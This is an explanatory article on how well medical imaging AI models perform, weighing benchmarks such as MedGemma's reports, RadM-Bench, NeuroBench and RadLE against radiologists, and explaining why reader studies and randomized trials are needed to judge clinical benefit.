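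The gain almost disappears on MedXpertQA, which requires medical knowledge as well as image reading, falling to 42 of 2,000 questions. If the two models disagreed on 600 questions, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.09. The report's abstract gives gains of 2.6% to 10% on "medical multimodal question answering", but these numbers match MedXpertQA's text-only questions. On those, the 4B model rose from 11.6% to 14.2% and the 27B model from 15.7% to 25.7%.

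According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google's researchers adjusted the prompts by hand to suit their MedGemma models. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest this may have inflated the gains over Gemma. Rerunning Gemma with its own best prompt would show the size of any inflation.

### From teaching cases to routine cases

Even if medical training clearly caused a model's win, the model may not win on a hospital's ordinary patients. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents RadM-Bench, which tests ten models on two sets of 360 radiology cases each. The researchers drew one set at random from Eurorad's teaching cases, with 40 from each of nine specialties. Radiologists at a Chinese teaching hospital selected the other set from routine examinations, also with 40 per specialty.

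Each model received the patient's history and images that a radiologist had selected, then listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. Diagnoses lower on the list earned less credit, and only the highest-scoring one counted. No clinicians answered the cases, so the study can't show how the models compare with doctors. The table gives average scores for the four proprietary models and two large open-weight ones.

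| Model | Teaching cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.48 | 0.75 |

o3 leads InternVL3 by 0.66 on teaching cases but by only 0.04 on routine cases, where their 95% intervals (0.69 to 0.90 and 0.66 to 0.85) largely overlap. A hospital that looked only at the teaching cases would greatly overestimate the benefit of paying for o3. The paper reports that all four proprietary models do worse on routine cases, but Gemini 2.0 Flash has the same average on both sets.

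Several differences between the sets could explain the changes. Rare diseases make up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones. The teaching cases are also online, so the models may have trained on them. Given only the patient's history, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set. This would be odd in a clinic but makes sense if the histories resemble textbook descriptions. On the routine cases, seven of the ten did better on common diseases.

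Language was another possible cause, since the routine histories were in Chinese. When the researchers machine-translated them into English, all ten models scored lower, nine of them significantly. Chinese text therefore probably didn't lower the proprietary models' scores, although the translation may have lost details. The experiment also can't rule out that the Chinese open-weight models had trained on similar records from other Chinese hospitals.

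RadM-Bench also shows how much benchmark scores can depend on a radiologist's preparation. Every model scored higher with images selected by a radiologist than with the history alone. But all eight models that could process full scans, played as video at ten frames per second, scored lower with them than with the selected images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Finding the important slices is part of making a diagnosis, and the selected-image test doesn't measure whether a model can do it.

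### Training on a hospital's own scans

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest recent evidence for specialized training. The paper presents Neuro-VL, an open-weight model that reads complete MRI and CT studies. The model was trained on nearly one million examinations from routine care at Michigan Medicine, a US health system, and its language component has 8 billion parameters.

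The team also built the test, NeuroBench, which has 31,975 questions with fixed answers. The cases come from 24 public datasets and from Michigan patients whose scans were not in the training set. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Gemma 4 on 16 of 17 combinations of task and dataset group. Its average lead was 15.9 points over GPT-5.4 and 16.9 over Gemma 4. The public datasets span 21 countries, so familiarity with Michigan's scanners is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

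The cause of the win is less clear. Neuro-VL has no vision-language base model as a control, because the team joined a new image encoder to Qwen3-8B, which accepts only text. The encoder's design may have helped as much as the data. NeuroVFM, an earlier specialist model trained on health-system data, averaged about 7 points below GPT-5.4. But it generates findings rather than answers, so GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from those findings, and some details may have been lost. Training an existing vision-language model on the same Michigan studies would help separate the effect of the data from that of the encoder's design.

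The questions may also have favoured Neuro-VL. For datasets with radiology reports, GPT-5 models wrote the test questions from the reports, and had written Neuro-VL's training questions in a similar way. For datasets with outlined lesions, the team used only cases with lesions larger than the median, so the results are less informative about small ones.

Neuro-VL's reports won 2.4 comparisons with GPT-5.4's for each one they lost, but a language model did the judging. Three clinical experts had checked this judge on 200 Michigan cases. For each case, they could see the images, the original report and two unlabelled candidate reports. None of the candidates came from Neuro-VL, so the check doesn't show whether the judge favours Neuro-VL's style.

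The most clinically interesting result concerns misleading prompts. Zhao and colleagues asked the models about 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. With a neutral question, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a significant abnormality 87.7% of the time. When the question assumed an abnormality and gave its location, this fell to 51.4%, while Neuro-VL stayed at about 97%. The team had trained Neuro-VL on examples of correcting false assumptions, so a general model might learn to correct them without training on a million brain scans.

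GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when the paper appeared in November 2026, and the team ran it with medium reasoning effort. Neuro-VL's win over GPT-5.4 is good evidence that specialized training can help a model beat a strong general one, but it doesn't show that Neuro-VL would beat GPT-6 Astra.

### Models against radiologists

Unlike RadM-Bench and NeuroBench, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested doctors as well as models. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, for which the lab chose 50 cases of the kind that radiologists often struggle with and kept them private. Radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Fifty cases is a small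 sample, but the 95% confidence interval for 15 correct answers is 19% to 44%, still far below the radiologists' score.

In September 2025, every major model in the test scored below the radiology trainees. Within three months, CRASH Lab tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model outscored the trainees but not the radiologists.

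RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Readers state how confident they are in each diagnosis, and may answer "I don't know". A fully confident answer earns ten points if correct and loses ten if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A reader who is fully confident every time and gets 120 cases right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If the same reader had answered "I don't know" to the other 80, the score would be 1,200.

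The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Much of the gap therefore comes from models being confident when they are wrong. Open-weight and medical models were further behind, and they attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

The lab chose unusually difficult cases, so these scores don't reflect routine radiology work. The scores also depend on what information and help the radiologists had. At work, a radiologist can read the patient's history, compare earlier scans and ask a colleague, but The Decoder doesn't report which of these the panel could do.

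How well models compare with radiologists can depend heavily on which cases are used. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a test with 95 quiz questions from a 2024 radiology conference. OpenAI's o1 got 59% right, which the researchers called comparable to expert radiologists, but the study included only two radiologists, too few to represent the profession. The open-weight Llama 3.2 90B got 33%. On RadLE in 2025, GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, scored below trainees.

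In Google's evaluation of MedGemma, one chest radiologist compared the model's report with the original for each of 306 X-rays and judged that 81% of the model's reports would lead to the same or a better clinical decision. The radiologist knew which reports came from the model, which could have biased the judgement in either direction. MedGemma's reports were at least as good as the originals for 68% of the normal X-rays but only 49% of the abnormal ones, so the overall result would change with the mix of patients.

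### Specialized or general models

Zhao and colleagues argue that general models can't acquire specialist skill without the private scans that hospitals hold. If they are right, a hospital or developer with access to such scans will keep an advantage. The opposing view is that general models improve so quickly that they soon overtake specialized ones. Google's two MedGemma reports give some support to both views. The table shows how many points MedGemma led or trailed Google's best general model on the same tests.

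| Test | MedGemma 4B against Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | MedGemma 1.5 4B against Gemini 3 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | +37.2 | +13.4 |
| Tissue samples | +27.1 | +10.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | +11.1 | −3.0 |
| Chest X-rays (CXR14) | +10.9 | +1.5 |
| Skin conditions | −9.2 | −10.5 |

MedGemma still leads on retinal photographs and tissue images, but by much less, and it has lost its lead on CheXpert. The general models' improvement could explain this, but so could Google's changes to the prompts between the two reports. On VQA-RAD, Gemini 3 Pro scores 60.9 for word overlap and MedGemma 1.5 scores 48.1, even though Google trained MedGemma on part of that dataset.

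The first position is stronger when cost is considered alongside scores. The *MedGemma Technical Report* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison has 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B. A hospital that wants to keep images on its own machines might accept a model that scores a few points lower.

A specialized model seems most likely to keep its advantage when the task is narrow and its developers have many labelled images that general models haven't seen. General models have the advantage when a question combines several findings with wide medical knowledge, as in MedXpertQA, or when the case is unusual, as in RadLE. Neuro-VL is an important exception because it covers many tasks and diseases within one part of the body.

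To check a specialized model's advantage on a particular task, such as finding strokes on head CT, a hospital could test four options on several hundred of its own consecutive scans, all taken after the models' release: the specialized model, its base, the best current proprietary model, and the same proprietary model with worked examples. Every model should get the full scan and the history that the radiologist had. If the specialized model beats its base but not the proprietary model, its medical training helped, but not enough to surpass the proprietary model. If it beats all of them, the hospital should repeat the test at a second hospital before concluding that the model reads scans better in general.

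### From a score to a patient

A model with a high score can have weaknesses that a doctor with the same score wouldn't have. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested models on 839 questions from Spain's 2026 entrance exams for specialist training. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly. But the difficulty of questions for human candidates and their difficulty for models had a correlation of only 0.40, so a model may fail on questions that most doctors find easy. García-Hidalgo warns that the scores don't establish clinical performance.

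A benchmark also leaves out the doctor who reads the model's answer. Suppose 100 patients have cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 80 of the cancers. A model finds 73 of those and 12 that the radiologist missed, for a total of 85. If the radiologist accepted all 12 new findings and kept the original 80, the total would be 92. If the radiologist rejected all 12 and dropped the seven cancers that the model missed, the total would be only 73. Accepting six of the new findings and dropping two correct ones would give 84, one fewer than the model finds alone.

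A reader study measures which of these happens. Doctors interpret the same cases with and without the model, usually weeks apart so they don't remember them, and researchers compare both sets of decisions with the confirmed diagnoses. The cases must include some the model gets wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest-imaging study in *Radiology* by Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Well-written explanations from a language model helped readers accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice. The researchers suggest that expertise may protect readers from advice that is persuasive but wrong. If so, a model that helps a specialist could harm a trainee's decisions, so a study should report results for each group.

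In reader studies, the doctors know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers, and disease is often far more common among the cases than in a clinic. In a prospective randomized trial, researchers randomly assign new patients to care with or without the model and track their outcomes. This can show whether finding more cancers leads to earlier treatment, whether false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies, and whether patients live longer.

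Such trials need many patients. In the example above, the radiologist's decision changes for eight of the 100 cancers. At that rate, a reader study would need about 380 cancers to detect a rise from 80% to 84%. A trial in which each patient gets only one kind of reading would need about 1,440 cancers in each group. If 1% of the patients have cancer, that means 144,000 patients per group. Researchers can run a smaller trial if they measure an outcome they can record for more of the patients, such as the time until a patient with a stroke gets treatment.

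Longer studies can also reveal effects on doctors, including harms that a benchmark can't measure. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

Zhao and colleagues have begun a study of clinicians working with Neuro-VL and plan a prospective evaluation. Because the model's weights are open, the researchers can use the same version throughout.
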